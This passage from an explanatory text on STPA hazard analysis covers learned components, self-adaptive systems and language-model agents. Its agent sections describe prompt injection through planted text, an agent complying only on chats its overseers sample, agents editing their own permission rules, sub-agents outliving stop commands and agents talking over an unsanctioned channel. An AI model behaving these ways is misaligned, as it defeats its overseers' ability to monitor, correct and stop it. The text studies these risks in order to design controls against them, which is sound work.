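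An analyst can easily leave somebody out of a diagram of a development process. The first diagram omits the doctors and the privacy staff, even though two of its four groups of loss scenarios are that the data team did not consult doctors and that the hospital anonymised the data inadequately. The collection and processing teams were also the same people. An analyst who saw two boxes could assume that the second team would check the first team's work, so the notes should record who fills each role.

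Across their three case studies, the researchers often found no feedback between the people who make a dataset and the people who train a model on it. Developers of text-to-image models, for example, commonly use datasets that another group collected earlier for its own reasons. In one scenario, the launch date leaves the analyst responsible for safety requirements without time to review the dataset. The manufacturer would have to change that date, which is its own command, because requiring a better dataset would not help much.

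The sepsis model was running but did not influence treatment, so the third analysis relies on simulated use. The researchers drew two structures for it. In the first, doctors may ignore the alarm, so the doctor is at the top and the alarm is feedback. In the second, the hospital requires doctors to act on the alarm, so the warning system is at the top. A change in hospital policy can therefore turn the software from a source of feedback into a controller without any retraining.

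### Loops for each stage and each layer

Few analysts include development in their control structures. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi et al.) surveys research that applies STPA to systems with machine learning, most often self-driving road vehicles. The first version covers 29 papers, and a later version covers 31. The survey's table marks only two papers as modelling development as well as operation, and both address security as well as safety. None of the papers models anything smaller than a whole software component.

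To fill both gaps, the Liverpool researchers propose DeepSTPA, a method that keeps the steps of STPA but greatly enlarges the control structure. The horizontal axis of the diagram follows the machine-learning lifecycle through data preparation, training, evaluation and deployment, with control loops at each stage. The vertical axis covers development activities and finer functions, down to the layers of the network. A *layer* is one stage of a network's calculation, which transforms the numbers from earlier layers and passes on the result. Each item has the same colour wherever it recurs, so an analyst who finds a problem in the deployed detector can trace it back through the tests and the trained model to the data.

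Their first case study is a small underwater vehicle that uses a YOLO detector to avoid obstacles. The losses are damage to the vehicle and to underwater equipment. For the second type of unsafe control action, in which giving a command causes a hazard, they add four subcategories: wrong, invalid, incomplete and perturbed. One entry is "Data with wrong labels", which they trace through faulty data preparation to an inaccurate detector that may contribute to a collision. They attribute the wrong labels to human error during labelling and require a check of the labels.

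The loops for each stage are an improvement because they lead to requirements that the development team can carry out. However, many of the entries are not control actions. Wrong labels are a state of the dataset, and the control action to examine is a person's decision to accept a label. "Raw data is not fed into the model" describes missing feedback to the detector, which ordinary STPA would cover in its fourth step. Naming the person and the decision makes it easier to ask what that person knew. For example, a labeller who sees one image at a time cannot tell that a dark shape moves in the next one.

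### Is a layer a controller?

DeepSTPA also lets a layer be the source of an unsafe control action, but a layer is not a controller by Leveson and Thomas's criteria of purpose, supervision and authority. It performs the same calculation on every input, has no goal and does not monitor the next layer. In an ordinary detector, it also receives no feedback about the result. During training, error signals travel back through the network, but the training program uses them to adjust every layer. The program is therefore the controller, and the layers are part of what it controls.

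Treating network layers as parts of the structure also raises a practical problem. An engineer can make the detector responsible for listing people near the path, but cannot say what the 40th layer must do to make that happen, because training spreads the work across the network. Senczyszyn and colleagues' division by phase avoids this problem. Unlike a layer, obstacle avoidance has a distance that an engineer can measure and a limit that the drone must respect.

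The Liverpool researchers' most detailed example of a layer is *non-maximum suppression*, which removes duplicate detections. Detectors often draw several boxes around one object. This step keeps the box with the highest confidence score and deletes any other that overlaps it by more than a threshold. The researchers note that too high a threshold leaves duplicates, and they suggest a validated value, typically 0.5. They also mention poor training of this layer as a possible cause of errors, but in a standard YOLO detector it is a written rule with a threshold that a person chooses, so it isn't trained. The example works well because an engineer can read this rule, unlike most of the detector.

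It is still worth examining. Suppose two people of the same height stand in line in front of the shuttle, one 10 metres away and the other 12. Boxes shrink in proportion to distance, so if the smaller box lies inside the larger one, the overlap is the ratio of their areas:

(10/12)² ≈ 0.69

With a threshold of 0.5, the detector treats the boxes as duplicates and deletes one. If the nearer person wears a dark coat and her box has the lower score, the detector deletes hers. A planner that keeps one metre from people would then aim to stop 11 metres ahead, beyond her. For the shuttle, a threshold that is too low is therefore more dangerous than one that is too high, and the developers cannot choose a safe threshold by counting duplicates. An analyst can find this problem by asking what happens between the image and the object list, without treating any layer as a controller.

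### The layered alternative, HILLS

Before DeepSTPA, the same group tried a method that does not need controllers. *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Conmy and colleagues, 2022) adapts HAZOP, a method from the chemical industry. A HAZOP team divides a system into *nodes*, each with a function, and combines guidewords such as "no" or "less" with properties of the node to imagine deviations from the design. The adapted method, HILLS, does this at three levels: the whole system, the machine-learning lifecycle, and the inside of the network.

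The case study is an underwater vehicle that finds a dock and enters it. At the system level, "no action" in the flow of camera data leads to an erratic path, and one remedy is an acoustic guidance system. At the lifecycle level, "wrong label" leads to inaccurate predictions. Qi and colleagues call this a *latent hazard* because the predictions cannot damage anything until hardware acts on them. Inside the network, they treat each layer as a node if there are five or fewer. Otherwise, they group the layers into blocks by function, such as extracting features.

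They also introduce five guidewords, four of which reappear as the subcategories in DeepSTPA. The fifth, "incapable", refers to data that nobody can label. In HAZOP, these words describe what can go wrong with a function or a data flow, so they fit wrong labels and damaged images better than STPA's concept of a command does.

HILLS is weaker at connecting its levels. Qi and colleagues link deviations across levels by matching guidewords, so they treat "no action" at one level and "no localisation" at another as possible cause and effect. But two deviations can share the word "no" and be otherwise unrelated, and the researchers concede that the approach works only if analysts choose identical words. They also sketch a Bayesian network, a diagram of how the probability of one event depends on others, but its numbers are only illustrative. In STPA, by contrast, the entry for each unsafe control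 action includes the hazard it leads to.

In HILLS, the team starts with the whole system and goes down a level only for hazards that it cannot deal with higher up. On the shuttle, driving slowly past parked vans protects people the detector misses, whatever the reason, so the team might never need to examine the network layers for that hazard.

### Whether a longer list is a better analysis

The Liverpool researchers conclude that DeepSTPA is more effective than STPA because its results are more comprehensive. The later version of their paper applies DeepSTPA to the emergency brake with a reinforcement-learning controller and compares it with ordinary STPA. The comparison is qualitative, with five example unsafe control actions and no totals. Other researchers did the ordinary analysis on a different braking system, so any difference could come from the system or the analysts as well as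 from the method.

Counting entries would not settle the matter either, because an analyst can lengthen the list by dividing boxes. If one "train the model" command becomes "set the learning rate", "set the batch size" and "choose the number of layers", the four types produce up to twelve entries instead of four, and all twelve may lead to the same requirement to test the finished detector. An extra entry is useful if it gives someone a new requirement. The loops for each stage often produce such entries, such as "Check the labels at dusk against the next image in the sequence", a task that no operational model would produce. Entries for network layers seldom add requirements unless an engineer can set or inspect the layer directly.

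### Updates that change the structure's assumptions

The development loop continues after the shuttles enter service, because the manufacturer can send them new software by radio. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon identify a class of loss scenarios in which retraining, updates or wider use outpace the safeguards. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), which applies STPA to the most capable AI models, includes a similar hazard in which the safeguards do not match the deployed model's capabilities or autonomy.

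On the shuttle, an update could create this mismatch by raising the top speed from 20 to 30 km/h. With the same half-second delay and dry-road braking, the supervisor's stopping distance increases from 7.9 to 15.7 metres. The supervisor's software has not changed, but a distance sensor that was adequate at 20 km/h may no longer reach far enough.

Telling remote operators about an update in advance may not be enough to keep their mental models correct. Suppose the new planner applies "go on past obstacle" to a whole row of vans instead of just one. If the manufacturer updates half the fleet first, the same operator supervises both versions and has to remember which one each shuttle is running. The operator's display has to show how each shuttle will interpret the command, and a shuttle should not install an update while it is waiting for the operator's permission.

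The regulator's beliefs can also become outdated. It approved one version of the planner, but the shuttle may now be running one several releases newer. The structure needs feedback on changes in behaviour as well as version numbers, because the regulator cannot tell from a version number that the shuttle now passes people at 1.1 metres instead of 1.5.

Repeating the whole analysis for every release is unrealistic if releases are frequent. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* reports that researchers found STPA too slow for rapid development and that developers often lack the expertise to use it. A workable compromise is to record the assumptions behind each result, such as a top speed of 20 km/h or the scope of a permission, and redo only the parts of the analysis whose assumptions an update changes. This depends on tests that can detect such changes, since developers may not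 notice everything that retraining has altered.

### Systems that adapt while they run

Some systems change their own configuration without a new software release. In *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis*, Simon Diemert and Jens Weber separate a *managed system, which does the work, from a *managing system*, which adapts it. The managing system contains four kinds of controller, which respectively monitor, analyse, plan changes and carry them out. The controllers share a knowledge store, which Diemert and Weber treat as a common process model. *Probes* carry information from the managed system to the managing system, and *effectors* apply the changes.

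This method treats the managing system as a possible cause of hazards, whereas earlier methods mostly assumed that it would carry out adaptations correctly. The analyst classifies each adaptation as one of four types, and the type determines what else to examine. The shuttle examples are invented.

| Type | What the system may change | Shuttle example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing that affects safety functions | Adjust the cabin heating |
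| I | Choose among options that engineers have shown to be safe in all operating conditions | Choose between two low speed limits |
| II | Choose among options whose safety depends on current conditions | Switch the supervisor between dry-road and wet-road settings |
| III | Generate options that it must assess while running | Let the planner keep learning during journeys |

Even in type 0, a probe that requests data too often could take processor time away from a safety function. For type III, the analyst also has to ask what happens if the managing system orders a fail-safe configuration too late or never orders it.

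Diemert and Weber applied the method to a water heater, a wireless sensor network and an underwater vehicle. They found 8, 29 and 45 unsafe control actions, respectively, and listed 12, 33 and 60 loss scenarios. The scenario totals partly reflect a decision to write only one or two scenarios for each unsafe control action, because there are too many possible combinations. They did not have a second team repeat the analysis. They also did not compare the method with ordinary STPA, but they describe a controlled trial that could do so.

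In the water heater, the monitor may record a change in the incoming water late, so the system chooses settings for the old conditions and overheats. The shuttle's type II adaptation has the same weakness. If rain starts and the monitor is late, the supervisor keeps its dry-road setting and the shuttle starts braking 7.9 metres from a person, although it needs 13.1 metres on a slippery road. It would hit the person at about 14 km/h. The engineers can make the wet-road setting the default and allow the dry-road setting only while recent measurements confirm that the road is dry. A late or missing message would then make the shuttle brake earlier than necessary.

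## Control structures for language-model agents

Retraining can change how the shuttle's planner drives, but the planner still issues only one kind of command, a trajectory for one vehicle. A *language-model agent* can issue many more kinds. It is a program in which a large language model, a network trained mainly to continue text, works on a task by using software tools such as an email account or a command line. The model writes a request, and the program runs the tool and adds the result to the text that the model reads before writing its next request.

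This is a feedback loop, and an analyst can draw it like any other. It is harder to decide where the controlled process ends and how to label the arrows.

### Text as command and as feedback

An agent's controlled process is everything its permissions allow it to change. For an agent with access to one calendar, that is the calendar, but for an agent with a command line and a company account, it is every file, database and service the account can change, including many unrelated to the task. The analyst should therefore start from the agent's permissions rather than a description of its job.

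An agent's hazards are hard to identify from the names of its tools. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes a calendar agent that can list events, change an event and send an email. A user books an appointment to treat a sexually transmitted disease, and it clashes with a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and mentions the appointment in the email that notifies colleagues. Both actions were part of its job. The harm came from sending private details it had read earlier to people who should not see them.

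To prevent this, Doshi and colleagues adapt the early steps of STPA to derive requirements from losses, then turn the requirements into rules that a separate program would check before every tool call. One rule forbids emails containing information that should be kept private from the recipient. Another requires the agent to notify every attendee after it changes an event. They tested the rules in a formal model, using software that searches every sequence of steps up to a fixed length, and found no leaks while the rules were in force. They have not yet built the program that would enforce the rules on a working agent. They also restrict the approach to agents with a narrow task, because precise safety requirements are difficult to write for a general-purpose agent. In STPA's terms, a responsibility such as "do whatever the user asks" is too vague for an analyst to work out what beliefs and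 feedback the agent needs.

Commands and feedback reach a language model through the same channel. In an airliner's brake unit, the pilot's request arrives on one input and the wheel speed on another, so the unit cannot confuse them. A language model receives its instructions, the files it opens and the web pages it reads as one stretch of text, and Doshi and colleagues point out that a tool's output can influence all of the model's later reasoning. They mention a case on the code-sharing site GitHub in which instructions planted in text led an agent to read private files and publish them. A control diagram would show that text as feedback, but it worked as a command from someone with no authority over the agent. An analyst can draw such text as feedback and then identify who can write it, since each of those people is a possible controller.

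### The agent as part of the controlled process

Two recent papers apply STAMP and STPA to *loss of control*, AI safety researchers' term for situations in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. The papers differ in where they place the AI in the control structure.

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) outlines several control arrangements. A person may control an AI directly, control a larger system that contains one, work through an automated controller, or use an AI to help make decisions. The arrangements can form levels, with the process that contains the AI at the bottom and managers, executives, regulators and the legal system above. Sideways links connect separate systems. The detailed analysis covers only the simplest case, in which a human controls an operating process that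 includes an AI. It excludes the higher levels and interactions among several agents.

For each part of this loop, they list ways in which control could fail:

| Part of the loop | Example of a cause |
|---|---|
| The human's control algorithm | The company depends on the AI, so nobody is willing to switch it off |
| The human's process model | The human underestimates the AI's abilities and relies on safeguards designed for a weaker system |
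| The controlled process | The AI carries out commands only when they do not interfere with its own goals |
| Actuators and sensors | The AI manipulates the check on who sent a command and treats the real controller as an impostor |

They try out the list on an imaginary intelligence agency whose AI agent reads suspects' chats and flags plans for a bombing. The hazard is an unidentified threat. Human controllers sample both flagged and unflagged chats to check how well the agent works. In one loss scenario, the agent can predict which chats the controllers will sample and follows its instructions only on those.

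All the unsafe control actions in this example, such as taking an inadequate agent out of service too late, belong to the human controllers. The agent's failure to flag a threat appears only in the fourth step, as an explanation for those actions. The same happens to failures of the shuttle's detector when an analyst draws the detector as a sensor. This placement suits an analyst who wants to know what the supervisors need, but it doesn't produce a systematic list of what the agent could do wrong.

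### The agent as a controller

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, which Carlucci and colleagues published in June 2026, includes such a list. Their scenario is a company that develops advanced AI and uses a coding agent internally. They define loss of control as a state in which people can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt the changes an AI makes, in time to prevent serious harm. Their structure has three controllers above one controlled process, the company's codebase:

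| Controller | Control actions |
|---|---|
| Safety and security oversight | Stop the agent; replace its output with a trusted model's response |
| Software engineer | Stop the agent; give it instructions by chat; change its permissions |
| Coding agent | Write code; execute commands on the computer |

Because the agent is a controller, the third step covers the commands it issues. Writing code after the engineer has cancelled the task, for example, is an unsafe control action. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies the same approach to a language model that assists safety analysts, drawing it as one controller among several.

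Carlucci and colleagues identify eight hazards. For each, they write one constraint to prevent it, another to detect it and restore a safe state, and a third to recover if losses have occurred. The table gives the first two constraints for four of the hazards.

| Hazard | Prevent it | If it happens anyway |
|---|---|---|
| The agent has more permissions than its task requires | Limit permissions to the minimum for the task | Revoke the excess before the agent uses it |
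| AI-generated work enters the codebase without effective independent checks | Verify it first | Flag the work and stop it from spreading |
| The agent acts faster than its overseers can detect a problem and intervene | Make oversight faster than any safety-relevant action | Slow the agent down or hold back its output |
| Other systems depend on the agent so heavily that nobody can safely shut it down | Avoid such dependencies | Restore the ability to shut it down before the agent continues |

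The third hazard, like the shuttle's stopping distance, can be worked out with arithmetic. The public documents that Carlucci and colleagues used describe monitoring that begins after a session ends, with human review about 30 minutes later. If an agent runs one command every ten seconds for an hour, it will have run 360 commands before the session ends, and a reviewer will first see a suspicious one about half an hour after that. By then, "Stop the agent" is useless unless another control has already intervened. Holding back the agent's output until someone has checked it would give the reviewer enough time.

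The structure is deliberately abstract and omits some things that matter for this kind of agent. An agent with a command line can affect much more than a codebase. The structure has one box for the agent, although the same public documents describe parallel agents designed to share findings and code. None of the seven control actions is directed at the engineer, so the oversight team has no command to withdraw an engineer's right to grant permissions. The researchers also list no unsafe control actions of the fourth type, stopping too soon or lasting too long, for any command. A permission that remains in force after its task ends would fit there if the analyst named the command "grant access".

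The researchers also looked for missing controllers at the top of the control structure. They used a related method called STECA, which examines early descriptions of a system for gaps, to compare developers' published safety frameworks with the control loops those frameworks imply. The documents name an executive team that may authorise internal use of a model before an audit is complete, but they name nobody with the authority to pause or restrict its use afterwards. The researchers acknowledge that such a person may exist without being mentioned publicly.

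Neither team tested its structure on a real deployment. Barrett and colleagues report that their framework was straightforward to apply, but they applied it themselves to a hypothetical system. Carlucci and colleagues reconstructed a generic company from public sources and call their results illustrative. They expect other analysts would draw a different structure from the same material, and they leave developers to check each hazard against their actual controls.

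### A coding agent for the shuttle

Suppose the shuttle's manufacturer uses a coding agent to maintain the software of the emergency-braking supervisor. The hazard is that a shuttle runs supervisor code that nobody independent of the agent has checked. The example is invented and has four parts besides the agent:

- The *repository* stores the code, its tests and its settings.
- The *test runner* runs the tests and reports which ones fail.
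- The *reviewer* is an engineer who assigns tasks and decides which changes to release.
- The *permission system* is a rule-based program that compares each of the agent's commands with a list and allows it, refuses it or refers it to the reviewer.

| Controller | Control actions | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Assign task; approve or reject a change; approve or refuse a referred command; stop the agent | The proposed change; the agent's explanation; test results; referred commands |
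| Permission system | Allow, refuse or refer a command | The text of the command |
| Agent | Edit a file; run the tests; run another command; propose a change | File contents; test results; output of commands; refusals |

The reviewer is at the top of the control structure, followed by the permission system, the agent, and the repository. The permission system is above the agent because it can block the agent's commands before they take effect. The test runner is on the feedback path. If a failed test automatically blocked a release, the test runner would have control authority, and the analyst would have to draw it as a controller.

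The table's list of the agent's commands understates what the agent can do. Suppose the permission system lets the agent edit any file in the repository and run the tests without asking. Tests are code that can delete data or contact another computer, so an agent that may edit and run them can do anything the test runner's account can do. This can cause harm even if the agent is only trying to complete its task. For example, it might write a test that begins by clearing a database, which is a common way to start from a known state. If the test runner's account is connected to the live database of shuttle incidents, the test erases the reports that the developers need, even though the agent used only permitted commands.

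The analyst cannot solve this by examining every sequence of commands. Four commands allow 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 different sequences of ten, even before anyone considers what the agent writes in each one. It is more practical to list the *effects* that could lead to the hazard or another loss, whatever commands produce them:

| Effect | When it is unsafe | What can prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Change the released code | Nobody independent of the agent has checked the change | Only the reviewer's account can release code |
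| Change or delete a test | The old test would have exposed a fault in the new code | The reviewer approves changes to tests separately |
| Change data outside the repository | The data are live, or there is no copy | The test runner's account has no access to live data |
| Change the permission rules | The agent gains access that nobody approved | The rules are in a place where the agent cannot write |
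| Start another process or agent | It outlives the task or has wider permissions | The program that runs the tools limits both |

This list remains useful when the manufacturer gives the agent a new tool. It can still omit an effect that nobody thought of, so the analyst checks it against the account's permissions, looking for the row that covers each thing the account can change.

In the fourth row, the hierarchy can break down if the permission rules are a settings file in the repository, because the agent can then edit the rules that limit it. The permission system is above the agent in the diagram but is also part of what the agent controls. This is a realistic concern because the public documents behind the June 2026 study describe internal agents that can read the code of their own safeguards and are technically capable of trying to modify it. An analyst can find the problem by following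 the arrow from the agent to the repository and checking which controllers read their settings from there.

The reviewer's feedback has a similar weakness. The change, the explanation and the tests look like three separate sources of information, but the agent writes the first two and may have edited the tests. Carlucci and colleagues describe how the explanation can *anchor* a review, so that even a careful reviewer confirms what the agent set out to do without judging the code independently. They derived this from how the tasks depend on one another and did not observe any reviewers. The manufacturer could reduce the risk by keeping a set of tests that the agent cannot edit and showing the reviewer the code before the explanation.

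### Agents that start other agents

A coding agent may divide a large task among other agents. If it starts three agents, each of those starts three more, and each of those does the same, there are 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40 agents. A stop command that ends only the first leaves 39 running. The June 2026 study includes this kind of loss scenario, in which processes that the agent started keep running after the agent has ended.

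The number of these agents is unknown until the task is under way, so the analyst cannot draw them individually. The analyst can instead draw one box for all of them and record which permissions they inherit, who receives their feedback and whether a stop command reaches every one. General methods for analysing coordination treat these agents as a group whose membership changes, but they usually assume the designers know how its members communicate.

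That assumption can fail. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that in the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another communicated over an unauthorized message board.

A control structure shows the channels that a design provides, so it has no arrows for unsanctioned ones. The analyst can look for possible unsanctioned channels by listing everything that two agents can both read and write. In the shuttle example, this includes the repository, where one agent could leave a code comment that another later reads as an instruction. Sharing a repository may be unavoidable, but once the analyst has drawn an arrow between the agents, the team can decide who should monitor that channel.

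### Does a hierarchy presume obedience?

Drawing the reviewer above the agent implies that the reviewer has authority over it. A critic could object that this overstates the reviewer's control, because the agent may not obey the reviewer. Pilots usually follow air traffic control because of their training, licences and the law, and brakes respond because pressure in a pipe moves a piston. A reviewer's instruction, such as "do not change the tests", works only if training has made the model follow such instructions, and engineers cannot confirm this by inspecting the network.

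The *STPA Handbook* addresses this in a passage headed "A control structure does not assume obedience". A downward arrow means only that the design includes a way to send the command. One of STPA's main goals is to work out how each element might behave in unsafe or unexpected ways, including by ignoring commands. Obedience can also be unsafe. In the imaginary intelligence agency, the controllers order the agent to flag every chat that contains a certain term, and the agent does not comply because the false alarms would overwhelm the staff. Forcing it to comply could increase the danger.

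This answers the objection for commands, but commands differ in whether they need the agent's cooperation. A chat message asking the agent to stop works only if the agent complies. Ending the agent's process, cutting its network connection or revoking its credentials works without its cooperation, provided the agent cannot block or reverse these actions. Carlucci and colleagues list a shutdown that depends on the target's cooperation as a cause of losses, and they require alternatives that do not depend on it if the normal shutdown fails.

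The reply is less satisfactory for feedback. An agent that can detect when people are checking it might behave well only then, whereas a worn wheel-speed sensor stays inaccurate when an engineer inspects it. The agent's overseers would have the most reassuring evidence in the cases where that evidence was wrong. An analyst can record this as a loss scenario, as Barrett and colleagues do, but STPA provides no way to find out whether it is happening.

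Barrett and colleagues also suggest that drawing a control structure for an AI too capable for anyone to control could be worthwhile because it might convince designers not to build the system. To do so, the diagram must reveal the lack of control, which an arrow for every command could easily conceal. The analyst can check for hidden gaps in control by crossing out every command that depends on the agent's cooperation and every report that the agent could have altered. In the shuttle example, this removes the instruction to leave the tests alone, the agent's explanation, and the results of any tests it can edit. It leaves the reviewer's exclusive right to release code, the code itself, and the tests that the agent cannot change. If nothing remained to enforce a safety constraint, the manufacturer would need to add another control or take away some of the agent's permissions.

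## Checking a control structure, and the evidence that it helps

One way to check a control structure is to cross out the commands that depend on an agent's cooperation. Leveson and Thomas list six simpler checks that suit any system and catch mistakes in the model before a team builds the rest of the analysis on it. The evidence that the finished analysis finds more dangers than an older method would is less solid than supporters of the newer method suggest.

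### Six checks on the shuttle

The shuttle's original table of controllers and responsibilities has at least one problem under each check:

| Check | Problem on the shuttle |
|---|---|
| Labels name information or functions, not hardware | "Video" names a medium, when the label should name what the remote operator has to see, such as the street ahead |
| No label is vague | "Alerts" could mean a low battery or a failed brake |
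| Every physical process has a controller | Nobody controls the doors |
| Responsibilities cover the safety constraints without gaps or conflicts | Nobody has to stop the shuttle for a person who walks up to its side |
| Each responsibility has the control actions it needs | The remote operator can stop a misbehaving shuttle only through the planner, which may be the part that is misbehaving |
| Each responsibility has the feedback it needs | The supervisor has no information about how slippery the road is |

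Leveson and Thomas allow exceptions to two of these checks. A process without a controller is often, but not always, a mistake, and a team working on an early concept may add the feedback later. Leaving the shuttle's doors without a controller is a mistake, because a passenger could fall out if the doors opened while the shuttle was moving.

The analyst finds the gap at the shuttle's side by tracing each constraint to a responsibility. One constraint requires the shuttle to detect anyone inside the minimum distance and stop. The supervisor brakes only for things in the shuttle's path, and the planner is responsible for choosing a path and speed, so neither has to react to someone who approaches from the side. A supervisor that also monitors the shuttle's sides would close the gap.

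The remote operator's stop command needs a different remedy. Engineers could add a command that reaches the brakes without passing through the planner. The analyst would then have to ask when an immediate stop is unsafe, for example on a level crossing.

### What a program can check

A program could find three of the six problems. It could catch "video" and "alerts" by comparing labels with a list of words to avoid, and it could find the empty cell where the supervisor's feedback on braking should be. It would miss the other three. The doors are not in the model, so there is nothing to flag. The constraint about people inside the minimum distance is linked to the supervisor, but a program cannot tell that the supervisor meets only part of it. The remote operator's responsibility has a stop command beside it, so that row looks complete.

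*Who Analyses the Analyser?* describes a tool that automates many such checks. A language model writes the analysis, and ordinary code controls its form. For every command in the control structure, the code creates four entries, one for each type of unsafe control action. The model must fill each entry with an unsafe control action or a reason why the type does not apply. The shuttle's table has nine commands, so the tool would create 36 entries. The code then flags words such as "adequate" and "timely" in constraints, and checks that each constraint has a named controller responsible for it. The tool won't produce a PDF or email the report until the errors are fixed or an engineer records a reason for overriding them.

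The form prevents a model from skipping a type of unsafe control action, but a completed form can still be wrong. In one test, the tool recorded eight entries as "not applicable" because the model's answers had been cut short. An auditor can trace these entries, but a hurried reader could mistake them for a judgement that the commands are safe.

A language model may help with checks that require understanding the text but little engineering judgement. Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, asked a model whether each of 75 pairs of hazards and losses from the Handbook belonged together. The model found every link that the Handbook lists. For a radiation therapy machine, half of the links it proposed were not in the Handbook, but on review the researchers judged some of these to be correct. One of them connects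 the hazard of exposing a bystander to radiation with the loss of injuring a bystander.

### What a SysML model adds

Teams often keep an STPA in Word or Excel. A single command may then appear in a diagram, a table of unsafe control actions and dozens of loss scenarios, and anyone who changes it has to find every copy. In SysML, a graphical language for describing systems, the command exists once as an element of a model, and diagrams and tables refer to that element. The Risk Analysis and Assessment Modeling Language (RAAML) extends SysML with elements for STPA, fault trees and other safety methods. The Object Management Group, a standards body, published RAAML in 2023.

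RAAML's examples devote only six pages to STPA, so Pennington and colleagues worked out a fuller procedure in their 2024 study for INCOSE, the systems engineering society. They used it to apply STPA-Coordination to the loyal wingman. The benefits they observed included traceability, easier revision, reusable elements, and a single authoritative version of the analysis.

Traceability would help the shuttle's engineers when an update raises the top speed from 20 to 30 km/h. If they have linked each result to the assumptions behind it, the software can list every constraint and scenario that assumes 20 km/h. It cannot find assumptions that nobody recorded, and it does not correct mistakes, so a command that points to the wrong controller will be wrong in every diagram.

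Pennington and colleagues needed more time to model each item as they moved from the control structure to the loss scenarios. They attribute this to a growing need for creativity and knowledge of the system, which software does not supply. They studied one case and did not repeat the analysis without SysML, so the study cannot show how much time SysML saves or adds. They suggest building the hazard analysis into the model that engineers already use for the design. An engineer who added a command to the design could then see at once that nobody had analysed it.

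Raeisdanaei and colleagues take a similar approach with a free software library that stores losses, hazards and responsibilities as Python objects. Developers can attach a responsibility to the code that carries it out. In one of their examples, developers cannot create a component that has no responsibility.

### The claim that STPA finds more

In the *STPA Handbook*, Leveson and Thomas claim that in many evaluations against fault trees, FMEA, HAZOP and other older methods, STPA always found every causal scenario that the older methods found and many more, often involving software or accidents without a failure. They add that STPA took much less time and money. They also say that in some cases the analysts did not know the system had already had an accident, and only STPA found the cause.

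Leveson developed the method and Thomas has helped extend it, so both have an interest in its success. The Handbook leaves out references on purpose, because it is a practical guide, and points readers to presentations from workshops at MIT. The claim that STPA never missed anything an older method found is unusually sweeping, given that the results depend on the analysts' skill.

### The aviation authorities' review

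Aviation regulators have examined the method themselves. *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024) describes a project sponsored by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). About 20 FAA specialists took part, with experts from the European and Brazilian regulators (EASA and ANAC), the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) and NASA. Most had worked in aircraft certification and safety assessment.

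The participants first chose the questions an evaluation should answer. They then learned STPA in meetings and workshops and applied it, in groups and alone, to real systems that had already gone through the standard safety process. The project compared their findings with the conclusions of that process, and then compared both with problems that had occurred in service, which neither the participants nor the original teams had known about.

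According to the report, the participants found flaws in design, requirements, operations and human interaction that the original teams had overlooked. All respondents agreed that STPA adds value beyond current practice and is a stronger way to identify critical assumptions about people and automation. Most believed it would have caught the automation and human factors problems in the Boeing 737 MAX more reliably than current methods. They recommended that safety assessments include STPA.

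The exercise with hidden problems is well designed, but the published results are mainly survey answers. The report does not give how many flaws participants found or missed in each system. Participants already knew how the 737 MAX had crashed when they judged whether STPA would have caught its flaws, and some had missed part of the discussion about it. The first author, John Thomas, also co-wrote the Handbook. The agencies did not adopt the findings as official positions, and the project did not test STPA on a complete certification programme.

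The report also summarises surveys of about 70 FAA staff who had taken earlier classes. They too thought the FAA would benefit from STPA, although one was "not sure how an oversight org would use" it directly.

### Comparisons with the older methods

An appendix to the same report summarises 60 uses and evaluations of STPA in aviation. Most come from talks at the annual STPA workshops, where a company that tried the method and abandoned it would have little reason to speak. Three of the summaries are more informative than the rest.

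The first concerns a Rolls-Royce engine control system for an airliner. After the system had passed independent reviews and two years of flight tests, analysts applied STPA and found 30 more causes of unsafe behaviour, which led to several late design changes. Other aircraft had engine controls with the same functions that were developed without STPA. On two later occasions, both engines of such an aircraft shut down unexpectedly. Thomas and Van Houdt report that the causes matched those that STPA had identified years earlier.

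A prediction is better evidence than an explanation made after the event, but its value depends on how many other predictions the analysts made. The STPA of drone supervision, for example, produced 130 scenarios, and a long enough list will match some later incident. To judge the method, a reader would also need to know how many of the predicted causes were real.

In another case, separate teams of professionals applied STPA, fault tree analysis and FMEA to a cooling system with automated controls and human operators. The teams did not know that the real system had had serious incidents. Only STPA identified the flaws that led to those incidents. This is close to a controlled comparison, but the summary omits the number of teams, the time each had, and who decided whether a team's scenario matched an incident.

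The more teams a study has, the less likely it is that only the STPA teams find a flaw by chance. Suppose the method makes no difference and exactly half the teams find a flaw. With one STPA team and one fault tree team, the STPA team would be the one that finds it half the time. With three teams of each kind, there are 20 equally likely sets of three successful teams, so all three would be STPA teams only 5% of the time.

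The third summary adds figures to Kip Johnson's comparison of STPA-Coordination with an official analysis of uncrewed aircraft. The official team used functional hazard analysis, which lists a system's functions and the effects of each one failing. Its analysis did not cover five of Johnson's nine coordination categories, which contained about 45% of the known hazardous scenarios. In the other four, it missed 55% of those that STPA found. Together, that is

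0.45 + 0.55 × 0.55 ≈ 0.75, or about three quarters of the scenarios.

But Johnson's method supplied both the categories and the scenarios. A danger that STPA overlooked would not be among the known scenarios, so the comparison can measure only what the older method missed. A fairer comparison would check each method against a combined list of both teams' findings and problems from service records.

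None of the comparisons in the appendix identifies a learned component in the system under study. One entry mentions artificial intelligence in the cockpit during flight tests, but it describes an application of STPA without comparing it to another method. The DeepSTPA comparison includes a learned controller, but it compares analyses of two different braking systems. These studies therefore support STPA most directly for conventional software and its human operators. They do not show how much STPA finds when a trained network makes the decisions.

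### Would another team draw the same structure?

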